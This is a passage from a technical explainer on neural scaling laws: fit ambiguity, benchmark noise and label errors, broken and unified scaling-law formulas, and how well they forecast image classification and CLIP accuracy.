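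*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) measured how large this ambiguity can be for loss. Its algorithm finds every set of constants that fits nearly as well as the best one. For a formula with one power-law term, these sets form a long, curved region in which the limit, the exponent and the multiplier change together. On synthetic data, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the lowest possible were extrapolated to 300 times the range of the training runs, where the compute they predicted for the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

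On four real collections of training runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's fit differed 14- to 146-fold. Part of this spread arose because the procedure stopped at fits 2% to 180% worse than the best. But the synthetic example shows that better optimisation does not remove the ambiguity. Benchmark accuracy is usually noisier than loss, so forecasts of accuracy are likely to be at least as uncertain.

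A power law can fit well by conventional measures and still forecast poorly. *Skaling* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to a grid of training runs and obtained an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. The formula's forecasts for the most distant runs were still off by 5.17% on average. Adding one constant, which lets model size and data interact, reduced the average error to 0.70%.

Testing a scaling law on larger held-out runs can expose such failures, but those runs may not be available. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues identified −0.40 as the better exponent from runs beyond one billion examples, which a forecaster with runs only up to 500 million would not have. That forecaster can hold out the largest existing runs, but then has to fit the curve without its most informative points. Success on the held-out runs also supports only forecasts that extrapolate a similar distance.

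### Sampling error near chance and near the ceiling

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, so its score has a sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for n independent questions and an accuracy of p:

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n )

With 1,000 questions, the standard error of measured accuracy is √(0.25 × 0.75/1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, at an accuracy of 25%. It is 1.6 points at 50% and 0.5 points at 97%. Near 25%, a 95% confidence interval of ±1 point would require about 7,200 questions.

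These figures make high scores look the most precise, but a fit depends on how far the score is from chance and from the ceiling. In M4 both distances appear as logarithms, so their relative errors matter. Suppose that chance is 25% and the ceiling is 98%:

| True accuracy | Standard error | Distance above chance | Distance below ceiling | Standard error relative to the smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
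| 27% | 1.4 points | 2 points | 71 points | 70% |
| 60% | 1.5 points | 35 points | 38 points | 4% |
| 97% | 0.5 points | 72 points | 1 point | 54% |

The middle score has the largest standard error but still provides the most information about the curve. A score near chance shows little except that the model has barely begun to learn the task. The model with a true accuracy of 27% will score below 25% about one time in 13, and M4 then requires the logarithm of a negative number. A score near the ceiling gives a fairly good estimate of the limit but little information about how fast the error is approaching it.

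Poor measurements distort the fit more when they are at the ends of the range. Lourie and colleagues show that, when the limit is known, an error at either end tilts the fitted line on logarithmic axes, which affects forecasts more the further they extend, while an error in the middle only shifts the line up or down. On a hard benchmark, the smallest models in a series often score near chance, so the least informative scores are among those that affect the fit most.

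The formula assumes that questions are independent, but in many benchmarks they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, and when Miller accounted for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Scores also fluctuate during training, even on a fixed set of questions. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested the last 30 saved versions of a one-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and found that scores varied over a range of 1.7 points. Their forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks tended to be worse for tasks where its scores fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.65.

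One remedy is to leave out the weakest models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits its curves only to runs that score at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores vary more and disturb the fit. This discards some of the runs that take the least compute. It can also introduce a bias, since a model whose true accuracy is just below the threshold stays in the fit only if luck raises its score, which makes the small models look slightly better than they are.

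### Mislabelled questions and the unknown ceiling

Researchers could avoid the trade-off between limit and exponent if they knew the limit in advance. Counting the wrong labels is the obvious way to find it. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

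The number of wrong labels is also uncertain. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared these labels with an earlier relabelling. Under similar rules, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong according to one set and 15.7% according to the other, and the two sets agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images.

A model can match a wrong label if its training data contain the same kind of mistake. Zhai and colleagues' largest model scored 90.45% in 2021, above the 88% ceiling obtained by subtracting 12% from 100%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a document-classification benchmark on which a model scores 98.8% although about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, so the model must reproduce most of the errors. Where a series of models levels off therefore depends partly on what the models have learned about the benchmark's mistakes from their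 training data. This fits Volkov and colleagues' finding that their corrections raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points for models trained on ImageNet labels, but by 5 to 6 points for general multimodal models.

Language benchmarks also contain errors. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 questions and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU is faulty. Some questions had the wrong official answer, and others had two correct options or none. In the virology section, 57% of the questions they checked had errors. Models usually scored lower on the faulty questions, but in law and formal logic some scored as well or better on them, perhaps because they had memorised the official answers. Correcting the answer can't fix every faulty question. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found items with duplicate options, or with answers that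 depend on an unstated convention.

A few points of uncertainty about the accuracy ceiling can change a forecast considerably. Suppose a model has an error of 18%, and a model with ten times the compute has an error of 10%. If the limiting error is 2%, the excess over that limit has halved from 16 to 8 points, and another hundredfold increase in compute should bring the error down to 4.0%. The same two measurements give a forecast of 3.1% if there is no limit, and 6.8% if the limit is 6.49%, as it would be if models missed every faulty MMLU question.

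## How does a broken neural scaling law describe a curve that bends?

M4 can fit an error rate that falls from chance to a limit, but only if it falls once and never reverses. A broken neural scaling law (BNSL) can also fit curves that fall more than once or reverse direction. Caballero and colleagues build it from several power laws, each covering its own range of scale, with smooth transitions between them.

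### The formula

y = a + b·x^(−c0) · ∏ (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i·f_i)

Here y is the error rate, loss or other measure of performance, and x is the quantity that grows, such as training examples, parameters or compute. The symbol ∏ stands for a product of n factors, one for each break.

| Constant | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of breaks, which join n + 1 power-law segments |
| a | The limit that y approaches if it keeps improving as x grows |
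| b | The height of the curve above a |
| c0 | The steepness of the first segment, whose slope is −c0 on logarithmic axes |
| c_i | How much steeper the curve becomes at break i |
| d_i | The value of x at break i |
| f_i | The width of break i, with small values giving a sharp corner and large values a gentle bend |

With no breaks, the product disappears and the formula becomes M2, the power law with a limit.

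### Why the segments are straight

Consider a curve with one break. Subtracting the limit and taking natural logarithms gives

ln(y − a) = ln b − c0·ln x − c1·f1·ln(1 + (x/d1)^(1/f1))

The first two terms on the right form a straight line with slope −c0, and the last term bends it. When x is far below d1, (x/d1)^(1/f1) is close to zero, so the last term is close to ln 1, which is zero. When x is far above d1, the 1 inside the logarithm hardly matters, and the last term becomes

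−c1·f1·(1/f1)·ln(x/d1) = −c1·ln(x/d1)

The constant f1 cancels out, and the slope is now −(c0 + c1). The value of f1 therefore affects only how gradually the slope changes. At any x, the slope is

−c0 − c1·s, where s = (x/d1)^(1/f1) / (1 + (x/d1)^(1/f1))

The weight s rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the break. As s goes from 0.1 to 0.9, x grows by a factor of 81^f1. For f1 = 0.1 that factor is about 1.6, so the break looks like a corner. For f1 = 0.5 it is 9, and for f1 = 2 it is more than 6,500, so the bend covers a wider range of x than many experiments do.

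Each further break adds a term of the same kind and changes the slope again. The segments are straight only after subtracting a from y, so y itself still flattens as it approaches the limit.

### A curve that leaves the chance level

Suppose that a test has four options per question, so that guessing gives an error of 75%, and that the lowest achievable error is 10%. The curve starts flat, so c0 = 0, and b is the distance from the limit to chance, 0.65. With c1 = 0.3 and f1 = 0.5, the formula is

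y = 0.1 + 0.65·(1 + (x/d1)²)^(−0.15)

At the break, the bracket equals 2, and 2^(−0.15) is 0.901, so the error is 0.1 + 0.65 × 0.901 = 0.69.

| Scale relative to the break | Error | Slope on logarithmic axes, after subtracting the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75.0% | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 74.9% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 68.6% | −0.15 |
| 10 | 42.5% | −0.30 |
| 100 | 26.3% | −0.30 |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | −0.30 |

Well beyond the break, every tenfold increase in scale halves the error's excess over the 10% limit. The error barely changes at scales well below the break. At a tenth of the break, it is only 0.1 points below chance, while the standard error on a 1,000-question test is 1.4 points. Someone with measurements only up to that scale would see a flat line and could not tell where the break will come, or whether there will be one.

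### What the older formulas leave out

Most of the older formulas are special cases of a BNSL. For example, the version of M3 that adds a constant to x contains the term β(x + d)^c, which equals βd^c·(1 + x/d)^c. The factor (1 + x/d)^c is a BNSL factor with f1 = 1.

| Family | Breaks | Slope before the break | Slope after the break | Width f1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, M2 | 0 | the same negative slope throughout | | |
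| M3, shift in 1/x | 1 | negative | zero | 1 |
| M3, shift in x | 1 | zero | negative | 1 |
| M4 with α = 1 | 1 | zero | negative | 1/c1 |

A curve reverses when its slope changes sign, and no slope in this table is positive. M4 cannot reverse for other values of α either, because it never returns to an earlier error rate.

M4 is the only one of these formulas that can have an inflection on linear axes, a point where progress goes from speeding up to slowing down. A BNSL can also have one. When its first segment is flat, its initial gain over chance is proportional to x^(1/f1), so the gain accelerates only if f1 is below 1. In the example above, f1 is 0.5, so the drop in error is proportional to x² at first. The error falls fastest when x is about 0.88 times its value at the break. M3 with a shift in x has f1 = 1, so its gain starts out proportional to x and can only slow down.

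### A curve that reverses

To make the error rise, c1 has to be negative and larger in size than c0. Take c0 = 0.3 and c1 = −0.5, so that the slope changes from −0.3 to +0.2. With a = 0.1, b = 0.1, f1 = 0.5 and x measured in multiples of d1, the formula is

y = 0.1 + 0.1·x^(−0.3)·(1 + x²)^0.25

| Scale relative to the break | Error |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.8% |
| 0.1 | 30.0% |
| 1 | 21.9% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
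| 100 | 35.1% |
| 1,000 | 49.8% |

The error reaches its minimum of 21.8% at x = 1.22, slightly above the break, and then rises. A curve that falls, rises and falls again, as in double descent, needs at least two breaks.

The formula has no upper bound on error, so if the last slope is positive, the predicted error eventually passes 100%. In this example, that happens at about 59,000 times the break. A forecast from a rising segment is therefore only sensible over a limited range.

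### Fitting the constants

To fit a broken neural scaling law (BNSL), Caballero and colleagues first try combinations of constants on a grid and keep the one with the smallest mean squared logarithmic error. Starting from that combination, they then use a nonlinear least-squares algorithm that adjusts all the constants together to reduce the error further.

The grid search is needed because least squares improves on its starting point only in small steps. If d1 starts far beyond the largest measurement, the curve has no visible break, and moving d1 slightly makes almost no difference to the fit. The algorithm can then settle on a curve without a bend even if the data have one. The amount of computation grows quickly, though. With ten candidate values per constant, a grid has a million combinations for one break and a billion for two.

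The fitting procedure adds 1 to the measured and predicted values before taking logarithms, to keep the calculation stable near zero. Under RMSLE, the measure used to score forecasts, a miss of one percentage point counts about 35 times as much at an error rate of 1% as at 50%. If the error rates are written as fractions, adding 1 reduces that ratio to about 1.5. The fit then gives much less weight to relative errors at low error rates than the test does.

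The number of breaks also has to be estimated from the data. Choosing it by eye is unreliable because a break with a small change in slope is hard to see. Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the few largest-scale points available for fitting, fitting curves with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and choosing the number that best predicts the points set aside. The final test uses separate points at still larger scales.

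Sometimes it helps to discard early points. If a curve has a sharp break followed by a gentle one, the points before the sharp break are of little use for predicting what comes later, but including them means the formula needs three constants to describe that break. Removing them allows a fit with a single break, and the same validation test can determine where to cut. Early points are still useful when few measurements lie beyond the break. In one of Caballero and colleagues' examples, which used distillation (training a model to imitate another model's outputs), only one of the fitted points was beyond the last break. A single point can't determine a slope, so the forecast had to use the earlier ones.

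### Where the formula came from

Caballero and colleagues took the idea from astrophysics, where smoothly broken power laws have long described how the intensity of radiation or the number of particles changes with energy. *Smoothly Broken Power Law Spectra of Gamma-Ray Bursts* (1998) presented a version with five constants and fitted it to bursts observed by the BATSE instrument. *SmoothlyBrokenPowerLaw1D*, a model in the Python astronomy library Astropy, also has five constants: the height at the break, the break's position, the two slopes and a smoothness. They correspond to the constants of a BNSL with one break and no limit a.

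The astrophysical example that Caballero and colleagues cite also shows how to justify the extra constants. In *Direct detection of a break in the teraelectronvolt cosmic-ray spectrum*, Ambrosi, An and colleagues (2017) used about 530 days of data from the DAMPE satellite, covering some 1.5 million high-energy electrons and positrons, to compare a single power law with a broken one over 28 energy ranges. In the broken fit, the exponent changed from about −3.1 to −3.9 at about 914 gigaelectronvolts, so the number of particles fell more steeply above that energy.

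Ambrosi and colleagues fixed the smoothness at 0.1 instead of fitting it, so the broken law needed only two more constants than a single power law. Adding them reduced chi-squared, a measure of misfit that accounts for each point's uncertainty, from 70.2 to 23.3. An improvement that large would be extremely unlikely if the single power law were correct. Scaling studies rarely have that many points or such well-measured uncertainties. Ambrosi and colleagues also wanted to establish that the break existed within their data, which is easier than forecasting beyond those data.

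A formula with one break had already appeared in machine learning. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained language models on text and then fine-tuned them on Python code. They measured how much additional Python data the pretraining was worth, and found that this "effective data" grew as k·D_F^α·N^β, where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data and N is the number of parameters. They then substituted this expression for the amount of data in Kaplan and colleagues' loss formula:

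L ≈ [ (N_C/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_C/(k·D_F^α·N^β) ]^(α_D)

The square bracket contains two powers of N. The steeper one dominates for small models and the shallower one for large models, so the loss has a break where they are equal. Hernandez and colleagues never fitted this formula to data, because they found that Kaplan and colleagues' original formula did not fit their Python models well enough to build on, even for models trained from scratch. Caballero and colleagues note that adding a limit to the formula would make it as flexible as a BNSL with one break.

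### The objection that it has too many constants

A BNSL with n breaks has 3n + 3 constants: a, b and c0, plus three for each break. It has six constants with one break and nine with two. M2 has three constants, and M4 has four if the chance level is known.

This is a serious problem when there are few models to measure. Brown and colleagues published benchmark scores for eight sizes of GPT-3. Caballero and colleagues fitted a BNSL to the seven smaller models on several tasks and predicted the score of the largest, which was more than ten times the size of the next largest. The BNSL has six constants, only one fewer than the number of points it was fitted to, so the curve can follow random variation almost as easily as a real trend.

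These forecasts were accurate, but they were for tasks where seven points were enough. Caballero and colleagues write that on many other tasks, scores vary so much between training runs that an accurate forecast needs considerably more points. Developers usually train each large model only once, so they may not know which kind of task they have. Collecting more points also costs money, which gives the companies with the most compute an advantage in forecasting.

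The objection is weaker when the chance level is known. If the curve starts flat at chance, then c0 is zero and b is the chance level minus a. That leaves four constants to fit (a, c1, d1 and f1), the same number as in M4. The extra constants matter most when the curve starts on a slope or has several breaks.

A more flexible formula can give a worse forecast. On a one-shot unit conversion task from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, the BNSL had an RMSLE of 0.0107, the highest error of the five formulas. Even M1, a plain power law, had 0.0083, and M3 had 0.0015. Caballero and colleagues examined plots of their poor forecasts on BIG-Bench and one image dataset. They suggested that the forecasts were poor because the largest fitted point was near or before a break and there were too few points to distinguish a break from noise.

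With enough breaks, a BNSL can fit any smooth curve, as its creators acknowledge. In the logarithmic form, each break adds a softplus term, ln(1 + e^t), which some neural networks use in their hidden units. A BNSL without a limit is therefore a small neural network with one hidden unit per break. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to prove that a version with several inputs can approximate any positive continuous function over a bounded range.

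Only forecasts on larger held-out runs are therefore evidence for a broken neural scaling law. The longest extrapolation in the 2022 work, to more than 100,000 times the compute of the largest fitted point, predicted the result for GPT-4. But it was tested on a single held-out point, and it predicted bits per word on OpenAI's code, which is a loss and not an accuracy. A comparison on a fixed set of tasks, such as the image classification benchmark, is a stronger test because the researchers cannot choose the examples after seeing the results.

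### Several inputs and opposing terms

A BNSL has one input, so it cannot describe how model size, data and training time interact. The Unified Neural Scaling Law (UNSL) of 2026 extends it to any number of inputs x_1, x_2 and so on, including settings such as the learning rate. Its basic component is

K = b · ∏ x_i^(−c_i0) · ∏ (1 + (∏ x_i^(c_ij) / d_j)^|1/f_j|)^(−f_j)

The index i runs over the inputs, and j runs over the breaks. With two inputs, the plot on logarithmic axes has flat planes that meet along smooth creases, instead of lines that meet at bends. A crease lies where the product of the powers x_i^(c_ij) equals d_j, so changing one input shifts where the break occurs in another. For instance, if the break occurs at a fixed value of parameters times tokens, a model twice as large reaches it with half as many tokens.

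The complete law adds these components together in three stages:

R = K(several inputs) + K(x_1 alone) + K(x_2 alone) + …

Q = 1/(1/R + 1/a_q) + 1/(R′ + 1/a′)

y = a_0 + 1/( 1/(Q + 1/(Q′ + 1/a_1)) + 1/a_2 )

A prime marks a separate copy of an expression with its own constants, and each a is a limit. Q can have more than one term of the same form as its second term, but one is usually enough.

In the first stage, the terms with a single input describe bottlenecks. For example, adding data doesn't reduce the term for model size. If R contains only the terms for parameters and tokens, with no breaks, adding a_0 gives the Chinchilla formula from Hoffmann and colleagues.

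The first part of Q, 1/(1/R + 1/a_q), sets an upper bound. It is close to R when R is much smaller than a_q, and close to a_q when R is much larger. The formula can therefore cap an untrained model's predicted error at the rate of random guessing. If R is a single power law, this part plus a_0 is exactly M4 with α = 1.

The remaining terms make reversals possible. The second part of Q represents the harm from poorly chosen settings, such as too high a learning rate. The term with Q′ represents overfitting, which becomes important when a model passes through the same data many times. Both terms can grow while the rest of the formula shrinks, and both have upper limits. In its simplest form, with one input and no limits, the idea is

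y = b·x^(−c0) + g·x^h

The first term falls with scale and the second rises, so the error turns upwards once the second term grows faster than the first one falls. This sum is itself a BNSL with one break, but the change of slope determines the width of the break through f1 = 1/(c0 + h). For the slopes in the earlier example, −0.3 and +0.2, f1 has to be 2, so the turn is much more gradual than with the value of 0.5 used there. Caballero and colleagues report in the 2026 paper that every reversal they observed seemed to follow this additive form. Using it removes a constant and rules out sharp reversals that an unrestricted BNSL could fit to noise.

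They tested the opposing terms directly by training a simple network on a toy dataset while varying the learning rate, the spread of the initial parameters and the number of training steps. They compared the UNSL with a version that had the same number of constants but no opposing terms. On the fitted points, the two had similar errors, with an RMSLE of 0.035 for the UNSL and 0.038 for the other version. On the held-out points, the UNSL had the lower error, 0.051 compared with 0.081.

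The number of constants is still a concern, because the complete law has 35 before any breaks are added if it has two inputs, every component in use and one term for poor settings. Caballero and colleagues limit overfitting by penalising large exponents and by choosing the number of breaks on validation points at the outer edge of the data. They then return those points to the data for the final fit, which they repeat from 20 random starting positions. They also now add only 10^(−16) before taking logarithms, instead of 1, so the fit minimises almost the same error that is measured in the test.

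The UNSL gave the best forecasts on 22 of 32 tasks (23 image and 9 language). The component K alone gave the best forecasts on only two, although with enough breaks it can approximate all the same curves. The added terms therefore improved the forecasts by making realistic shapes easier to find from limited data, not by allowing more shapes.

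## How well do broken scaling laws predict image classification?

On a benchmark of 72 image classification tasks, the broken neural scaling law (BNSL) gave the most accurate forecast on 50. It was far ahead of M4, the runner-up, on ImageNet and on pictures of birds, and only slightly ahead elsewhere. Most of these forecasts probably extrapolated to no more than twice the scale of the data used to fit them.

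### The 72 tasks

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues built the benchmark to compare M1 to M4 and released the learning curves for others to use. They pretrained six networks on JFT-300M, Google's image collection:

| Family | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| BiT (residual networks) | BiT/50/1, 61 million parameters | BiT/101/3, 494 million |
| Vision Transformers | ViT/S/16, 32 million | ViT/B/16, 110 million |
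| MLP-Mixers | MiX/B/16, 73 million | MiX/L/16, 226 million |

They then measured each network's error rate on ImageNet, Birds 200 (bird species), CIFAR-100 (small pictures of 100 kinds of object) and Caltech101 (101 kinds of object), using 5, 10 or 25 labelled pictures per class. Each combination of the six networks, four datasets and three numbers of labelled pictures is a separate task, which makes 72 tasks.

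The horizontal axis shows the number of images a network has processed in pretraining, counting repeats. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues pretrained on only 12 million images, accuracy on ImageNet eventually peaked and then fell as training continued. Until the peak, a repeated image helped about as much as a new one, so they counted all the images up to that point and dropped everything after it. This removes the part of each curve where overfitting makes the error rise, so BNSL's ability to describe reversals hardly matters on this benchmark, and any advantage it has must come mainly from describing bends better.

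### Wins and average errors

Caballero and colleagues fitted BNSL to the 72 curves in 2022 and got the older formulas' errors from the benchmark's creators. BNSL had the lowest extrapolation error on 50 tasks (69.44%), M4 on 10 (13.89%), M3 on 7, M2 on 3 and M1 on 2. Before BNSL was added to the comparison, M4 had been the best formula on more than 70% of the tasks.

BNSL had one of its clearest wins on 10-shot ImageNet with BiT/101/3, where its RMSLE was 0.0067, compared with 0.031 for M4, 0.074 for M3, and 0.127 for both M1 and M2. If the true error rate were 30%, typical misses would be about 0.2 percentage points for BNSL, 0.9 for M4 and 4 for the plain power law. The margin over M4 is uncertain because Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' own paper lists M4's error on this task as 0.017, and it is unclear why the two figures differ. BNSL still wins if the lower figure is correct, and it also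 beats M4's figures in that paper on the other five 10-shot ImageNet tasks.

A count of wins gives narrow and wide margins the same weight. On 10-shot CIFAR-100 with MiX/L/16, for example, BNSL won with an error of 0.0475 against 0.0485 for M3. Average errors also reflect the size of the margins. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide a second set of averages in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, where they refitted BNSL to the same curves as a baseline for their own method. The first two error columns in the table average the results that Caballero and colleagues list task by task.

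| Dataset | Tasks won by BNSL, of 18 | M4 | BNSL, 2022 fit | BNSL, Lee and colleagues' fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 15 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Birds 200 | 16 | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| Caltech101 | 8 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.091 |
| All four | 50 of 72 | 0.0415 | 0.0316 | 0.0406 |

In the 2022 fit, BNSL's average error is 24% lower than M4's. In the later fit, it is only 2% lower. BNSL still leads on ImageNet and Birds 200, though by less, while M4 does better on CIFAR-100 and Caltech101. Lee and colleagues report almost exactly the same averages for M4 as the 2022 results imply, so the two groups very probably tested on the same points and differed in how they fitted BNSL. Such a difference is plausible because fitting BNSL involves six or more constants, a grid search and a choice of how many breaks to use. Each group also had a reason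 to favour its own method.

The 72 tasks are also not fully independent. The 5-, 10- and 25-shot results for a network on a given dataset come from the same pretraining runs and test images, so a lucky or unlucky run can affect all three. The tasks cover only 24 combinations of network and dataset, all of which use the same pretraining data.

### Why the Caltech101 forecasts fail

BNSL's worst results are on Caltech101 with the two MLP-Mixers:

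| Network | Labelled pictures per class | M1 | M4 | BNSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiX/B/16 | 5 | 0.243 | 0.073 | 0.019 |
| MiX/B/16 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.192 | 0.204 |
| MiX/B/16 | 25 | 0.083 | 0.165 | 0.193 |
| MiX/L/16 | 5 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.163 |
| MiX/L/16 | 10 | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.213 |
| MiX/L/16 | 25 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.149 |

On three of these tasks, BNSL's forecasts were typically off by about 20%. The five tasks that BNSL lost here account for 41% of its total error over the whole benchmark. Without them, its average error would be 0.020, compared with 0.034 for M4.

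Caballero and colleagues attribute these failures, like their poor BIG-Bench forecasts, to having too few points to tell a nearby break from noise. The results for MiX/B/16 with 10 and 25 labelled images fit this explanation. M1, which cannot bend, beat both of the formulas that can, as it would if they had followed a bend that did not continue. With five labelled images, however, BNSL's error on the same network was less than a tenth of M1's, so the MLP-Mixer design can't be the whole cause. A flexible curve fitted to a few noisy points can predict very well or very badly, and it may be impossible to tell which from those points.

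This doesn't explain why M4's average error is also more than five times as high on Caltech101 as on ImageNet. Part of the reason may be that good networks make few mistakes on Caltech101, so the same amount of noise has a larger effect on RMSLE. For example, a network with an error rate of 5% on 5,000 test pictures has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, which is 6% of the error rate. This may affect BNSL more than M4, because the 2022 fitting procedure gives little weight to relative errors at low error rates.

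The fitted points contain more information than BNSL captured. Lee and colleagues' own method, which uses a neural network trained on synthetic scaling curves, had an average error of 0.051 on Caltech101, a little over half that of their BNSL fit.

### How far ahead the forecasts reach

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted each formula to the points up to half of the largest scale and tested it on the rest, so the forecasts extend to at most about twice the largest fitted scale. Caballero and colleagues do not state which points they held out on these tasks. They almost certainly used the same split, since otherwise their errors would not be comparable with the ones they received from the benchmark's creators.

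Error rates change little when the number of training images doubles. One of the invented curves from the discussion of plain power laws, with an exponent of −0.40 and a limit of 25%, falls from 36.9% at 500 million images to 34.0% at one billion. Repeating the last measurement, 36.9%, as the prediction for one billion images would be off by 8%. BNSL's average error of 0.6% on ImageNet is much better than that, but its average of 7.7% on Caltech101 may not be.

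Caballero and colleagues also tried longer forecasts, extrapolating the ImageNet error of MLP-Mixers to more than ten times the largest number of images in the fit. They describe the result as accurate, but show it only in a plot, without giving a numerical error or comparing it with M4. BNSL does better on ImageNet than on any other dataset, so the plot is weak evidence about a tenfold forecast for a dataset like Caltech101.

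Another test used the lowest error rate that any of Zhai and colleagues' Vision Transformers reached at each level of compute. On 10-shot ImageNet, BNSL had an RMSLE of 0.0088 and M3 had 0.0147. With fine-tuning on ImageNet instead, BNSL had 0.0054 and M3 had 0.0057. The stated uncertainties overlap in both cases, so these results do not establish that BNSL is better than M3 when compute is on the horizontal axis.

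JFT-300M is proprietary, which limits how far researchers outside Google can check the benchmark. They can fit new formulas to the published curves, as Lee and colleagues did, but they can't train another network on the same images, repeat a run to see whether a bend on Caltech101 is real, or extend a curve tenfold.

### The 2026 law with several inputs

The horizontal axis of the 72-task benchmark combines the number of distinct images with the length of training. The Unified Neural Scaling Law (UNSL) can treat them separately. In 2026, Caballero and colleagues tested it on 23 image tasks, again using JFT-300M runs. Twenty-one of the tasks varied both the number of images and the number of training steps, for seven networks tested on ImageNet, Birds 200 and Cars 196, a dataset of car models. The other two also varied the size of a Vision Transformer.

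| Formula | Tasks with the best forecast |
|---|---|
| The full UNSL | 14 (60.87%) |
| UNSL without the overfitting term | 5 |
| UNSL without the overfitting term, the term for poor settings or the upper bounds | 2 |
| BNSL extended to several inputs | 2 |
| Formulas from other researchers | 0 |

All the serious competitors were reduced versions of the UNSL that its creators made themselves. Comparing the full formula with reduced versions is a good way to find out which parts help. The overfitting term seems to help slightly. Over the 21 tasks with two inputs, the average RMSLE is 0.016 with the term and 0.018 without it.

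The comparison is much weaker evidence of how the UNSL would do against a strong outside rival. The main outside rival was a 2023 formula by Muennighoff and colleagues, which extends the Chinchilla formula to repeated data. On the ImageNet task with three inputs, it had an RMSLE of 0.254, against 0.017 for the UNSL. But it was designed for the loss of language models, and it has no upper bound, so it can't level off at the error rate of random guessing. The comparison left out M4 because M4 accepts only one input. It also left out Caltech101 and CIFAR-100, the datasets on which BNSL had done worst, so we don't know whether the UNSL would do better on them.

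### Zero-shot classification by image-text models

Unlike the networks above, a CLIP model can classify pictures from a new dataset without labelled examples from it. It consists of an image network and a text network, which are trained together so that the output for a picture is similar to the output for its own caption and unlike those for other captions. To test the model on ImageNet, an evaluator writes a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and takes the caption whose output is most similar to the picture's as the model's answer.

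In 2022, Caballero and colleagues used BNSL to extrapolate the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of some of OpenAI's CLIP models, but again showed only a plot. The main work on scaling laws for CLIP models has used simpler formulas. In 2023, Cherti and colleagues derived the first reproducible ones and described ImageNet error as a plain power law in compute, with no lower limit on error. They found that zero-shot classification improved faster with scale for models trained on OpenAI's private collection of 400 million image-caption pairs than for models trained on the public LAION-2B collection. The public collection was better for retrieval, which means finding the picture that matches a caption.

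Nezhurina and colleagues, including Cherti, later pointed out weaknesses in that study. It covered only three training lengths, of 3, 12.8 and 34 billion pairs. LAION-2B has about two billion distinct pairs, so the longest runs used each one about 17 times, and heavy repetition makes further training much less useful. A curve fitted to such runs mixes the effects of scale and repetition.

For their own study in 2025, they trained models in 15 configurations on 11 amounts of data, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion pairs, and kept the number of repeats below three. They did the same for MaMMUT, a model that learns to write captions as well as to match them. They then fitted the lowest error at each level of compute with the version of M3 that adds a constant to x. To test the formula, they fitted it only to runs below 2.5 × 10^20 FLOPs and forecast the larger ones, with and without the limit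 term:

| Held-out model | Compute relative to the cutoff | Measured accuracy | Forecast with limit | Forecast without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/16 | 1.6 | 76.1% | 74.7% | 76.9% |
| CLIP L/14 | 2.1 | 76.6% | 75.3% | 77.8% |
| CLIP H/14 | 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| MaMMUT L/14 | 1.04 | 74.9% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| MaMMUT L/14, trained longer | 2.5 | 78.4% | 77.3% | 79.5% |
| MaMMUT H/14 | 5.7 | 79.4% | 79.7% | 82.5% |

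The formula without a limit gave better forecasts for the two CLIP models within about twice the cutoff, and its forecasts became clearly too optimistic only at four to six times the cutoff. A benchmark that stops at twice the cutoff could therefore have favoured the wrong formula here, which is a reason to be cautious about the 72 image tasks too.

The formula with a limit was never off by more than 1.4 points, but its 95% confidence intervals were too narrow, and four of the six measured accuracies lay above them. Nezhurina and colleagues calculated the intervals from the uncertainty in the fitted constants, which ignores the possibility that the formula itself is slightly wrong. When they raised the cutoff to 5 × 10^20 FLOPs, one of the four accuracies left to predict was still outside its interval.

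Repeated training data makes forecasts for the largest training runs hard to judge. For a MaMMUT model trained on 12.8 billion pairs, counting repeats, they forecast an accuracy of 82.0% if nearly all the pairs were distinct. This run took about four times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The actual model reached 80.3%, and they attribute the shortfall to its having seen each pair about nine times. Repetition may be the cause, but the CLIP model mentioned earlier had the same amount of repetition and fell only 0.4 points short of its forecast. Either repetition harms MaMMUT more, or the MaMMUT forecast was too high. Testing these explanations would require a larger public dataset.

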